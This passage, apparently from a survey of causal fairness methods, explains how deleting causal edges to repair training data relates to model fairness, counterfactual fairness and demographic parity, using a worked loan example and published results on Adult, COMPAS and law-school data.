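Sorting the columns into admissible and inadmissible takes less work than drawing a full causal graph, but it still requires causal and moral judgements. In experiments on the COMPAS dataset, Salimi and colleagues treated age and prior convictions as admissible, while Pirhadi and colleagues treated both as inadmissible, so they removed different things from the same data even though both described their aim as fairness.

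A factual mistake in the sorting can also defeat the repair. Suppose a user of CausalPre wrongly believes that race does not affect postcode, and so lists postcode as an additional variable. This in effect leaves the arrow C→Z out of the graph. The program then regenerates approvals from postcode and income, and the gap falls only from 0.33 to about 0.258, the same as after dropping the race column.

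Faithfulness matters mainly for measuring the result of a repair. The lender whose direct penalty exactly offsets the advantage from postcode has a ROD of 1, a perfect score, despite using both race and postcode. Capuchin's full constraint would detect the problem because it also compares postcodes. But a good ROD after a repair doesn't show that the unfair paths are gone unless no effects cancel out.

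The methods also assume that the file records the variables that matter. An unrecorded variable on an unfair path does little harm if the program regenerates the outcome from admissible variables alone, because the variable's influence disappears with the old outcomes. An unrecorded qualification can do much more damage. Suppose College II's file omits qualifications, and a user lists department as the only admissible variable. The data then violate the constraint, because men and women in the same department have different admission rates. Independent coupling or CausalPre would give everyone their department's average admission rate, 83% in department A and 36% in department B. College II had admitted 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women, all on merit, but the repaired file would show about 40 men and 60 women admitted.

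## Whether a model trained on the repaired data is fair to real people

A lender that trains a model on repaired data will apply the model to new applicants, whose postcodes and incomes have not been repaired. A dataset can therefore pass a fairness test while the model trained on it discriminates. Whether this happens depends largely on which edge of an unfair path the analyst deletes.

### Two places to cut the postcode path

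Suppose an analyst in the loan example rejects both the direct path and the path through postcode. After deleting C→Y, the analyst can break C→Z→Y at either edge. Deleting C→Z gives everyone in the new file a 55% chance of a favoured postcode, whatever their race. Deleting Z→Y leaves postcodes as they were but stops them from affecting approvals. In both files, the only remaining approval gap is the 0.08 that income explains.

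| Change to the file | What a model learns from it | Gap in the file | Gap in predictions for real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete C→Y and C→Z | 0.15 + 0.3Z + 0.4I | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| delete C→Y and Z→Y | 0.315 + 0.4I | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| replace race with coin flips | the same as after dropping the race column | 0 | 0.258 |

A model trained on the file without C→Z learns that a favoured postcode raises the chance of approval by 0.3. This doesn't add to the approval gap between races in the file, where postcode no longer depends on race. But 80% of real applicants with C=1 live in a favoured postcode, compared with 30% of those with C=0, so the model's use of postcode adds 0.15 to the gap between them.

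The last row follows an example in *Beyond Privacy* (2023), in which someone copies a real dataset but fills in the protected attribute at random. The copy looks perfectly fair because the protected attribute is unrelated to everything else. But the outcomes still contain the old discrimination, and a model can learn it from the other columns.

Testing the model on held-out records from the repaired file would not reveal either problem, as van Breugel and colleagues warn. The model has to be tested on the features of real people. Fair outcomes for those people aren't needed, because the gap depends only on the model's predictions.

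The main D-BIAS repair of the Adult data cut only edges that started at gender, so a model trained on the repaired data could still predict lower incomes for single people, and most of the women were single. Cutting edges next to the protected attribute makes sense for simulating a society where gender doesn't affect marriage or working hours, but it gives real people little protection.

### DECAF's definition of fair data

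DECAF defines fairness relative to the population on which the model will be used. A data distribution P′ is fair with respect to a population P if the best possible predictor trained on P′ satisfies the chosen fairness criterion when applied to P. Van Breugel and colleagues consider this definition useful for publishing data when the publisher does not trust users to care about anything except predictive performance.

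An analyst can check a condition for conditional fairness using two graphs, the repaired graph and one that describes the real population. The analyst takes the outcome's Markov boundary from the repaired graph, meaning the columns that make all others useless for predicting the outcome. Each of these columns must either be admissible or be d-separated from the protected attribute in the real population's graph, meaning that the two have no connection once the admissible variables are held fixed.

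The proof is short:

1. The best predictor of Y uses the probability of Y given all the other columns. By the definition of the Markov boundary, this equals the probability of Y given the boundary columns alone.
2. Compare real people who have the same admissible values. Any admissible boundary columns are equal for all of them, and the condition makes the other boundary columns independent of the protected attribute.
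3. The prediction depends only on these columns, so it is also independent of the protected attribute among these people. That is conditional fairness.

Step 2 requires the columns to be independent of the protected attribute jointly, not just individually. Two columns could each look like a coin flip but always match for people with C=1 and always differ for people with C=0, so together they would reveal race perfectly. The graphical condition rules this out because at least one of the columns would have a path to race.

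In the loan example, deleting C→Y and C→Z leaves postcode and income in the boundary. Postcode fails the condition because it still depends on race among real applicants with the same income. Deleting C→Y and Z→Y leaves only income, which is admissible. DECAF removes edges at the outcome because the analyst can control which columns predict the outcome in the new file, but cannot change how race affects the columns in real life. If the distributions are faithful to their graphs, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

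CausalPre, by Zheng and colleagues, has the same advantage because it changes only the rule for the outcome.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, argue that the quadratic programme of Zhang and colleagues gives no guarantee for new people, who come from the original, unfair distribution. This criticism fits methods that rewrite features better than it fits the quadratic programme. The programme normally rewrites only the outcome's probability table, so the repaired data should have the same distribution of features as the real population. However, the programme's results on real records show that it can fail in another way.

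### Four classifiers on Adult and the Dutch census

Zhang and colleagues repaired the training portion of each dataset, trained four kinds of classifier on it, and applied them to the original test records. They then measured the direct effect of sex on the predictions and its indirect effect through marital status. The repair was meant to keep both at or below 0.05.

| Classifier | Adult, direct | Adult, indirect | Adult, accuracy before and after repair | Dutch, direct | Dutch, accuracy before and after repair |
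|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.045 | 0.047 | 81.7%, 81.3% | 0.059 | 83.5%, 81.9% |
| decision tree | 0.023 | 0.042 | 81.8%, 80.6% | 0.103 | 82.5%, 81.4% |
| random forest | 0.022 | 0.050 | 81.8%, 80.6% | 0.098 | 83.1%, 81.6% |
| support vector machine | 0.023 | 0.041 | 81.8%, 80.5% | 0.099 | 83.7%, 82.1% |

On Adult, all four classifiers stayed within the threshold. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for logistic regression and about 1.2 points for the others. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, so 1.2 points is roughly a fifth of these models' improvement over that baseline.

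On the Dutch data, the predictions of all four classifiers exceeded the 0.05 threshold for direct discrimination. The repair had lowered the direct effect in the data from 0.220 to 0.049, so even a small increase would cross the threshold, and in the predictions of three of the classifiers the effect was about 0.10. On Adult, the direct effect also grew, from 0.013 in the repaired data to between 0.022 and 0.045 in the predictions, but it started further below the threshold and stayed under it.

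The increase probably occurs because a classifier turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Suppose the repaired data give women in certain circumstances a 48% chance of a prestigious occupation, and men in the same circumstances a 53% chance. A classifier that picks the likelier outcome will predict "no" for all of these women and "yes" for all of these men. If both chances are on the same side of 50%, it will make the same prediction for both groups. A direct effect of 0.10 in the predictions means that, on balance, a tenth of the women would have received a better prediction if the model had treated them as men.

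Completely deleting the direct edge avoids this problem in principle, because if men and women in the same circumstances have exactly the same probability, no cut-off can separate them.

### How a fair dataset can produce an unfair classifier

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, derive an exact relation between the gap in the training data and the gap in a classifier's predictions for the same people:

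gap in predictions = gap in training data + error bias

error bias = (FP₁ − FN₁) − (FP₀ − FN₀)

FP₁ is the share of group C=1 for whom the model predicts approval but the data record a rejection. FN₁ is the share for whom the model predicts rejection but the data record an approval. FP₀ and FN₀ are the corresponding shares of group C=0.

The best version of the loan repair shows how large the error bias can be. After C→Y and Z→Y are deleted, low earners have a 31.5% chance of approval and high earners a 71.5% chance. A classifier with a 50% cut-off approves every high earner and nobody else, so it approves 60% of applicants with C=1 and 40% of those with C=0. This gap of 0.20 compares with 0.08 in the repaired data. False approvals exceed false rejections by 4.5 points in C=1, while false rejections exceed false approvals by 7.5 points in C=0, so the error bias is 0.12. The decisions still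 satisfy conditional fairness because applicants with the same income receive the same decision.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) describes the same change for individuals using the margin complement, which is a person's yes-or-no prediction minus their original score. In the loan example, it is +0.285 for high earners and −0.315 for low earners, and the difference between the groups' averages is again 0.12. The paper separates each causal effect into a part due to the scores and a part due to the cut-off, which can widen or narrow a disparity. The gap in the loan example would close with a cut-off of 30%, which approves everyone, or 80%, which approves nobody.

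Zhang and colleagues also give a guarantee for people outside the dataset. If the repair changes only outcomes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the discrimination in the population is no larger than the absolute value of the two terms' sum plus a margin t. When the learning algorithm chooses among H possible classifiers,

δ = 4H² × exp(−n₁n₀t² / n)

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups and n is their total. The loan example has eight combinations of race, postcode and income, so there are 256 possible yes-or-no rules. With 10,000 applicants divided equally between the groups, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.08, larger than the usual threshold of 0.05. In practice the guarantee is far too cautious. In the simulations described next, before any repair, the average discrimination measured on the training records differed from the true figure by less than 0.01, even with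 only 500 records.

For those simulations, Zhang and colleagues fitted a causal model to Adult and treated it as the true population. They counted every causal effect of sex on income as discrimination, for a total of 0.13. They generated 100 training sets of each size, removed the discrimination by changing either outcomes or features, and trained a decision tree on each modified set. Finally, they randomly flipped some of each tree's predictions, at different rates for men and women, to reduce the error bias.

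| Training records | Outcomes changed: gap in the data | Outcomes changed: gap in predictions | Outcomes changed, predictions flipped | Features changed: gap in the data | Features changed, predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.107 |

One repair removed almost all of the discrimination from the outcomes in the training data, but about half of it came back in the predictions of a model trained on that data. One probable cause is that the repair changed too few outcomes to alter the most likely outcome in most groups of similar people. Flipping predictions then brought the gap well below the threshold. Flipping did not work for the repair that changed features, because it balanced the decision tree's errors on altered records, while the real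 population had unaltered ones. With 10,000 records, about four-fifths of the original discrimination remained.

The random flips have drawbacks that the experiment did not measure. To reduce the loan classifier's gap from 0.20 to 0.05, a lender could reject a random quarter of the C=1 applicants whom the model had approved. The lender would also need to know each applicant's race when making the decision.

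### Remedies and their costs

Deleting edges that point directly to the outcome is the simplest remedy, because the model's users don't have to do anything further. But the model also loses everything the variable could legitimately predict. In the loan example, deleting Z→Y as well as C→Y lowers the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73.

Another remedy is to transform the features of new people as well. Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", the distribution closest to the real one among those where the unfair effect is zero or within chosen limits. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains that their method then maps each new person into that world before making a prediction.

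Suppose a lender has the model trained without C→Y and C→Z. Instead of using an applicant's real postcode, it could average the predictions over the repaired mix of postcodes:

0.15 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.4I = 0.315 + 0.4I

Deleting Z→Y produces this same rule, so the extra step gains nothing here. Transforming features person by person can preserve more information, but it often requires knowing the applicant's race. Every user of the model must also apply the transformation correctly, which removes much of the convenience of repairing the data once.

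On the small COMPAS dataset, Zheng and colleagues found that OTClean generally predicted better, but removed less discrimination, when it also altered the test records.

A developer can also constrain the model directly. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) argues for this because removing every feature affected by the protected attribute may seriously reduce accuracy. In the loan example, doing so would leave no features. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) limits the average effect of the protected attribute along a collection of unfair paths.

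If such a constraint requires only the combined effect through C→Y and C→Z→Y to be zero, the linear model with the smallest squared error keeps the full weight on postcode and offsets it with a direct penalty on C=1, as in the earlier example of a lender whose unfair effects cancelled out. Requiring each effect to be zero separately would prevent this and leave income as the linear model's only input.

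Developers also have to build fairness constraints into every new model, and to do so they need access to the protected attribute and some causal knowledge. Zhang and colleagues add that these constraints are usually hard to optimise exactly, so developers replace them with approximations that can introduce further bias.

A repair can also change the outcomes enough to offset differences in people's features. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald, 2023) does this without a causal graph. The method estimates each synthetic person's chance of a positive outcome, adjusts the women's chances until their distribution approximately matches the men's, then draws new outcomes for the women.

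The researchers trained four kinds of model on the repaired data and tested them on original records at 101 cut-offs from 0 to 1. The average gap between men and women fell from about 0.20 to between 0.01 and 0.02 on the Adult data, and from about 0.29 to 0.02 or less on the Dutch data. AUROC fell by about 0.04 on the Adult data and 0.05 to 0.06 on the Dutch data.

These results are good evidence that changes to outcomes can carry over to real people at any cut-off. But the method aims for demographic parity, so it also removes differences that an analyst might accept. The models probably had access to sex, since Krchova and colleagues do not list it among the columns they removed. If so, the models could learn to give women a bonus that offsets their other features, which is the opposite of deleting the direct edge. American lenders could not legally use such a model.

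### When the population or the columns change

DECAF's guarantee for conditional fairness depends on the population named in the definition. Suppose the lender also gives a weight of 0.2 to long employment, which is equally common in both racial groups in the area where it collected the data. DECAF would keep the edge from long employment to approval. If the lender expands to a region where 70% of the C=1 group and 30% of the C=0 group have long employment, the model's gap grows by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and applicants with equal incomes no longer have equal average chances across groups.

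A model that uses only admissible variables remains conditionally fair in any region, although its overall gap changes with the income gap. Fairness through unawareness also holds in any population, because it only requires that the model not use race. Moving a model to a different population can even reduce its gap. For example, the model trained without C→Y and C→Z would have a gap of 0.08 in a city where race did not affect postcode, if incomes were the same as before.

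Removing a column can undo a repair. Suppose a user receives data repaired by deleting C→Y and Z→Y, then drops income and keeps race. Race now helps to predict approval because it helps to predict income, so the best model gives members of C=1 a bonus of 0.08 for their race alone. If the user drops race too, postcode partly replaces it as a predictor of income and regains a weight of about 0.04.

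Adding a column is less dangerous if the program has redrawn every approval from income and fresh random noise, because no other column can then improve the predictions. A repair that keeps most of the lender's original decisions offers less protection. For example, if some branches treated C=0 applicants more harshly, adding a branch column could give the model a new way to learn that pattern.

The guarantee also doesn't hold if the user chooses a different outcome to predict. A dataset with repaired approvals may still contain discriminatory interest rates or credit limits, and a model trained to predict those would learn that discrimination. With DECAF, the analyst would have to choose new edges to delete and generate another dataset. *Synthetic Data* (2022) describes creating a single "fair" dataset for all of an organisation's purposes as an unsolved problem.

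## How edge deletion relates to counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction for a person to be the same as if their protected attribute had been different, with everything that attribute causes changed accordingly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced this standard. It concerns how a model treats an individual, which the gap between two groups does not show. Deleting every path from the protected attribute produces outcomes that meet the standard, but a model trained on those outcomes may not meet it.

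### From a person to their counterfactual

Let X stand for a person's other features and U for all the noise terms. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, c), every alternative value c′ and every prediction y,

P(Ŷ with C set to c = y | X=x, C=c) = P(Ŷ with C set to c′ = y | X=x, C=c)

Both sides of the equation that defines counterfactual fairness use the same real person's record, so the definition compares people with themselves rather than with others who have the same features.

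The calculation has three steps. The example applicant is from group C=0 and has an unfavoured postcode and a low income. Each noise term is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

1. **Infer the noise.** Members of C=0 get a favoured postcode if their postcode noise is below 0.3, so this applicant's is between 0.3 and 1. By the same reasoning, their income noise is between 0.4 and 1.
2. **Change the attribute.** Set C to 1.
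3. **Recompute.** Members of C=1 get a favoured postcode if their noise is below 0.8, which gives this applicant a 71% chance of one. The chance of a high income is 33%.

A model trained after deleting only C→Y predicts 0.15 + 0.3Z + 0.4I, which does not use race as an input. The model is still not counterfactually fair, because it gives this applicant a 15% chance of approval but would have given the same person about 50% on average had they belonged to group C=1.

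Kusner and colleagues require more than equal average predictions under do(C=0) and do(C=1), because a rule could pass that weaker test while strongly harming half of the people and strongly favouring the other half.

### Predictors that meet the standard

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Changing the attribute does not change these variables, so the prediction stays the same. In the loan example, race affects both postcode and income, so a predictor limited in this way would have to give every applicant the same score.

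Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a predictor, with increasingly strong assumptions:

- **Level 1** uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not affect.
- **Level 2** assumes that hidden causes, such as a student's knowledge, are independent of the attribute, and infers them from the records.
- **Level 3** assumes an exact equation for each variable, calculates each person's noise from it, and uses the noise as an input.

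The loan example has only two income levels, which hide most differences between people. To see how Level 3 works, suppose instead that income in thousands of dollars is

income = 30 + 10C + U

where U averages zero, has a standard deviation of 12 and is independent of race. An applicant from C=0 who earns 34 has U = 4. As a member of C=1, the same person would earn 44 and still have U = 4, so a prediction that uses only U would not change.

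Calculating U requires knowing the applicant's race, so dropping the protected column can make a model unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer set prices using a linear regression of accidents on car colour alone, it would charge members of that race more. A regression on both car colour and race would be counterfactually fair, because the race term cancels race's effect on the choice of colour.

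The trick fails if race also affects the outcome, as in the loan example. The race term then also includes that effect, so the prediction still changes with race.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, with race and sex as protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affected every recorded feature, which ruled out Level 1.

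For Level 2, they assumed that a hidden variable, knowledge, affected the exam score and both sets of grades. For Level 3, they predicted each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, then used the prediction errors as inputs. The table gives the root mean squared error on the held-out fifth of the data.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| full | exam score, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
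| unaware | exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | the parts of exam score and earlier grades that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The counterfactually fair predictors had higher errors than the full model, by 6% at Level 2 and 5% at Level 3. Level 3 did better because its stronger assumptions let it extract more information about each student.

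To check the two unfair models, the researchers treated the Level 2 causal model as true and used it to simulate students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on scores and grades in the fitted model.

This check assumes that knowledge is independent of race. If worse schools have left one group knowing less, the Level 2 model attributes the difference to bias in the scores. BaBE, the method that corrects biased measurements, would treat the same difference as legitimate. The experiment cannot show which treatment is right.

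### What deleting every path achieves

Suppose an analyst deletes edges until no directed path leads from C to Y, then regenerates the outcome. Call the new outcome Y*. The link to counterfactual fairness takes three steps to derive:

1. The altered equations calculate Y* only from noise terms, surrogate values and variables that C does not affect. The surrogates are unrelated to the person's real C, so they count as additional noise.
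2. Changing C after inferring a person's noise therefore changes nothing that goes into Y*.
3. Y* has the same distribution for that person whichever value C takes, so it is counterfactually fair in the altered model.

A predictor trained on Y* does not necessarily have this property, because C may still affect real applicants' features. The predictor is counterfactually fair in the real world if C does not affect its inputs, or if the user first converts each input to the value it would have in the altered model.

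| Edges deleted in the loan example | What a model learns | Counterfactually fair to real applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| C→Y, Z→Y and I→Y | 0.515 for everyone | yes |
| C→Y, C→Z and C→I | 0.15 + 0.3Z + 0.4I | no |
| C→Y, C→Z and C→I, with applicants' features converted | 0.15 + 0.3Z* + 0.4I* | yes, if the conversion is correct |

Z* and I* are the converted postcode and income. The model in the first row is fair but useless. The model in the last row can be useful if the conversion preserves enough information about each person.

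### Keeping each person's noise

The table uses an applicant from C=0 who earns 34 to show what different conversions preserve. Its last column gives the correlation between converted income and U across all applicants.

| Conversion | New income | Correlation with U |
|---|---|---|
| set C to its average of 0.5, keep U | 39 | 1 |
| draw C at random, keep U | 34 or 44 | 0.92 |
| draw both C and U at random | anyone's income, 35 on average | 0 |

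DECAF draws both at random, which does no harm when it generates training records, because those records describe invented people whose outcomes it generates from their new incomes. But converting a real applicant's income this way would discard everything the income reveals about that person. The D-BIAS tool has this problem even though it edits real people's records. Its simulation leaves out the noise terms, so after a user deleted C→I, nothing of the original 34 would remain.

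Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, describe the method behind FairAdapt, which keeps a person's rank instead of calculating U from an assumed sum. With C=1 as the reference group, the conversion is

new value = F₁⁻¹(F₀(old value))

F₀ gives the share of people in C=0 whose value is at or below the person's, and F₁⁻¹ gives the value at the same position in C=1. If incomes follow a bell curve, 34 is at about the 63rd percentile of C=0, and the 63rd percentile of C=1 is 44. If incomes in C=1 were twice as spread out, that percentile would be 48. The method uses random forests to estimate these positions among people who have the same values of the variable's other causes.

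*Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) uses ranks to construct a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. The idea of such a world comes from *What Is Fairness?* (2022). In the paper's credit example, gender affects the loan amount, savings and credit risk. The method replaces each woman's values for all three in the training data with the values at the same rank among men of her age. It also converts a new applicant's loan amount and savings before making a prediction.

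FairAdapt describes the conversion as changing a person's protected attribute. Bothmann and colleagues change only the variables downstream of it, so they do not have to say what it would mean to change someone's gender. They also don't require a person to receive the same decision in the real and fictitious worlds, since only the decision in the fictitious world counts. But if a woman would have had the same ranks as a man, their model is also counterfactually fair, because it uses only her ranks and her age.

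Choosing women instead of men as the reference group mainly raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk. In simulations, the method approximated the intended world. It also identified the people discrimination had harmed most by comparing predictions before and after the conversion.

A lender could object that the applicant will repay the loan from an income of 34, not 44. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) considers the similar case of a business owner whose community is prejudiced against them. Silva, who also co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, accepts that the risk of default is real. He suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, and using public funds or tax incentives so that applicants do not bear the whole cost of failure. Without such support, approving the loan could leave the applicant in debt. The objection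 is weaker for postcode, where the lender's past approvals may reflect prejudice rather than ability to repay.

### Deleting only the unfair paths

An analyst can accept this objection for income and still reject the influence of postcode. Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction would have been the same if the protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that this becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness when every path is unfair.

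In the loan example, suppose that C→Y and C→Z→Y are unfair. If the analyst deletes C→Y and Z→Y, the model predicts 0.315 + 0.4I. Changing race along the unfair paths would change an applicant's postcode but not their income, so the prediction would stay the same. If the analyst instead deletes C→Y and C→Z, the model still uses postcode, so the prediction would stay the same only if the user converts postcodes first.

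Nabi and Shpitser limit the average effect along the unfair paths. To make a prediction, they average over the variables whose distributions they have altered, ignoring the person's own values for those variables. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, keeps more information about each person. She infers the noise behind each affected variable, removes the unfair part of the variable, and predicts from what remains. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) similarly proposes extracting the fair hidden part of each variable and using it as input to any standard predictor.

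Applying Chiappa's approach to the loan example, with C=1 as the reference group and the noise terms used earlier, gives these approval chances for low earners:

| Group | Favoured postcode | Unfavoured postcode | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C=0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| C=1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The averages match, but neighbours with the same income and an unfavoured postcode receive different predictions because of their race. Most members of C=1 live in favoured postcodes, so living in an unfavoured postcode is more informative about a member of C=1 than about a member of C=0. Keeping people's noise therefore requires using their race when making the decision, which American lenders generally may not do. Deleting Z→Y avoids this, but the predictions then ignore postcode.

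Chiappa compared her method with Nabi and Shpitser's on the Adult income data, treating the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. A model that used everyone's real values was 82.7% accurate. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 73.8% accurate when the limit on the unfair effect was too loose to matter, and 73.4% accurate with a strict limit. The averaging therefore caused nearly all of the loss. Predicting a low income for everyone is slightly more accurate than their method, at 76%.

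Chiappa's own method was about 78% accurate at the setting she considered fair. She chose that setting because the inferred noise looked similar for men and women, and did not base the choice on how much each person's prediction would change. The comparison is good evidence that averaging discards useful information, but weaker evidence that her predictions met the path-specific standard.

### FairPFN: learning from simulated cuts

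All of these conversions need a causal graph or at least an ordering of the variables. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, instead trained a neural network on simulated datasets in which they had already cut the edges. They created each dataset as follows:

1. Generate a random causal model with a two-valued protected attribute that has no causes.
2. Simulate people from it, including their features and a biased outcome.
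3. Set the weight of every edge leaving the protected attribute to zero, then recompute each person's outcome with the same noise.
4. Give the network some people's biased features and outcomes as examples, and train it to predict the fair outcomes of others from their biased features.

Because step 3 keeps the noise, the network learns to predict what would have happened to the same simulated people without the deleted edges. Training used about 1.5 million causal models and took about three days on one graphics card. To use the network on a new dataset, an analyst only has to provide the data and say which column is the protected attribute.

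Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 simulated datasets. On 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate, even though some of those methods had access to the true causal quantities. The average effect of the protected attribute on predictions was usually small, but it reached 0.2 in either direction on some datasets, mostly those with fewer than 250 records.

On the law-school and Adult data, the average effect was below 0.01. Individual predictions changed by less than 0.05 on the law-school data and less than 0.2 on Adult when the researchers simulated a different race or sex. The simulations relied on assumed causal graphs, so they do not test whether the network found the real causes.

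FairPFN removes every effect of the protected attribute, so an analyst cannot keep the effect that passes through income while removing the one that passes through postcode. It handles one protected attribute at a time. On the law-school data, it reduced the influence of race but made predictions more closely related to sex. If the protected attribute has causes of its own, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier and leaves the discrimination in place.

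Training on causal simulations is not enough to make a model fair without deleting edges. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu and Khalil, 2026) tested TabPFN, a related network that learned from simulated causal data to predict ordinary outcomes. TabPFN was more accurate than the models it was compared with, but its fairness gains were moderate and inconsistent.

### What data cannot settle about individuals

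Even with a correct graph and unlimited records, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person as a member of another group. The postcode table in the loan example fits populations that differ sharply in this respect:

| Postcode a person would have | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| favoured in either group | 30% | 10% |
| favoured only as a member of C=1 | 50% | 70% |
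| favoured only as a member of C=0 | 0% | 20% |
| unfavoured in either group | 20% | 0% |

In both populations, 30% of C=0 and 80% of C=1 live in favoured postcodes. In population A, a member of C=0 who lives in a favoured postcode would certainly also have lived in one as a member of C=1. In population B, the chance of this is only one in three. Using the same noise term for both groups means assuming population A. That is plausible if belonging to C=1 never reduces anyone's chance of living in a favoured postcode, but the data cannot confirm it.

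Silva makes the same point about continuous variables. Suppose each person has one income noise term as a member of C=0 and another as a member of C=1, and the two terms have correlation ρ. Someone in C=0 who earns 34 would earn 40 + 4ρ on average as a member of C=1, which ranges from 36 to 44 depending on ρ. FairAdapt's answer of 44 assumes ρ = 1. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups could not reveal ρ, because each person would still be in only one group.

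The uncertainty can be large enough to change the result of an audit. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes the positive switch rate, the share of rejected people whom the model would have approved if their protected attribute had been different. In the loan example, a classifier that approves only high earners has a rate of 20% if each person's income noise would stay the same in the other group, but 52% if their income in one group is unrelated to their income in the other. The records and the classifier's decisions are the same in both cases.

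*PC-Fairness* (2019) addresses this by calculating bounds, the range of effects that fit the data. It groups people by how each variable would respond to its causes, as in the postcode table. Other guarantees do not depend on individual counterfactuals. Plečko and Meinshausen show that their adapted data still satisfy certain group-level standards, such as demographic parity, even if the assumed counterfactuals are wrong. Which standard holds depends on the graph and the variables the analyst accepts.

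Nabi and Shpitser object to the cruder repair by Zhang and colleagues, which deletes edges when the data cannot determine an unfair effect. They call this "redefining success", because the altered graph no longer describes reality. They would rather measure the missing variables, use bounds, or limit the effect along a larger set of paths, where the data can determine it. The last option works only if that effect is at least as large as the unfair one, for example because the effects along all the paths have the same sign. Their objection is convincing if someone changes only the graph, but the repair also regenerates the outcomes without the deleted edge, which removes postcode's influence from the new data however large it was.

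The counterfactual question can also be vague. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has judged likely to reoffend. A white Bob might have had white parents but grown up in the same neighbourhood, or he might have grown up somewhere else. An analyst has to choose between these comparisons before calculating anything. This difficulty is related to the objection that race is not a separate cause.

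### The dispute over demographic parity

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that this causal reasoning leads back to demographic parity, a much simpler standard, and they offer two proofs.

The first shows that a counterfactually fair predictor has equal prediction rates across groups if the noise it uses is independent of the protected attribute. This is because its predictions depend only on the noise, which has the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for Berkeley admissions when there are no hidden common causes.

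The second proof starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and defines its prediction as the person's hidden noise. This noise is independent of the protected attribute, so a new predictor that outputs it is counterfactually fair.

Silva rejects the second proof because it treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. For instance, suppose the lender in the loan example approves high earners from C=0 and low earners from C=1, accepting 40% of each group. Demographic parity holds, but if each person's income noise stays the same when their group changes, every approved applicant would have been rejected had they belonged to the other group.

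The lender's rule is counterfactually fair only if everyone who would earn a lot in one group would earn little in the other. Such a population fits the data, and Rosenblatt and Witter's construction in effect assumes it. They acknowledge that they are free to choose the causal model and that their result need not hold for a model chosen in advance. Their proof therefore shows that one can construct a causal model in which a predictor is counterfactually fair, which is much weaker than showing that the two standards are equivalent.

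*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more realistic example. A university could satisfy demographic parity by admitting only those women who had faced few barriers, which would not help the other women.

Silva agrees that the first proof works for simple graphs, but it does not cover graphs with common causes. For example, the company that hires solely on education is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, even though it hires believers and non-believers at different rates. The proof does not cover path-specific fairness either. The loan model that uses only income meets the path-specific standard but still has a gap of 0.08.

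In practice, the two approaches can produce similar results. One of Rosenblatt and Witter's simple algorithms adjusts each group's outcomes to the overall mean and standard deviation:

new value = overall mean + overall SD × (old value − group mean) / group SD

In the income example, this formula changes 34 to 39.3, close to the 39 that comes from setting C to its average and keeping U. It preserves the order of people within each group, so it would not produce the lender's reversed treatment of C=1. Rosenblatt and Witter report that two such algorithms were fairer, more accurate and faster than the three levels of Kusner and colleagues. But Rosenblatt and Witter's version of Level 1 only dropped the protected column, which Silva calls the opposite of the original method.

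Anthis and Veitch show that the matching group standard depends on how the bias arose. They consider three cases:

| Source of bias | Equivalent group standard | Difference between groups in their experiment |
|---|---|---|
| the protected attribute affects how the outcome is recorded, but not the true outcome | demographic parity | −0.0005 |
| the attribute and the outcome affect who enters the dataset | equal error rates | −0.0021 |
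| the attribute and the other features affect who enters the dataset | positive predictions are equally reliable in each group | 0.0040 |

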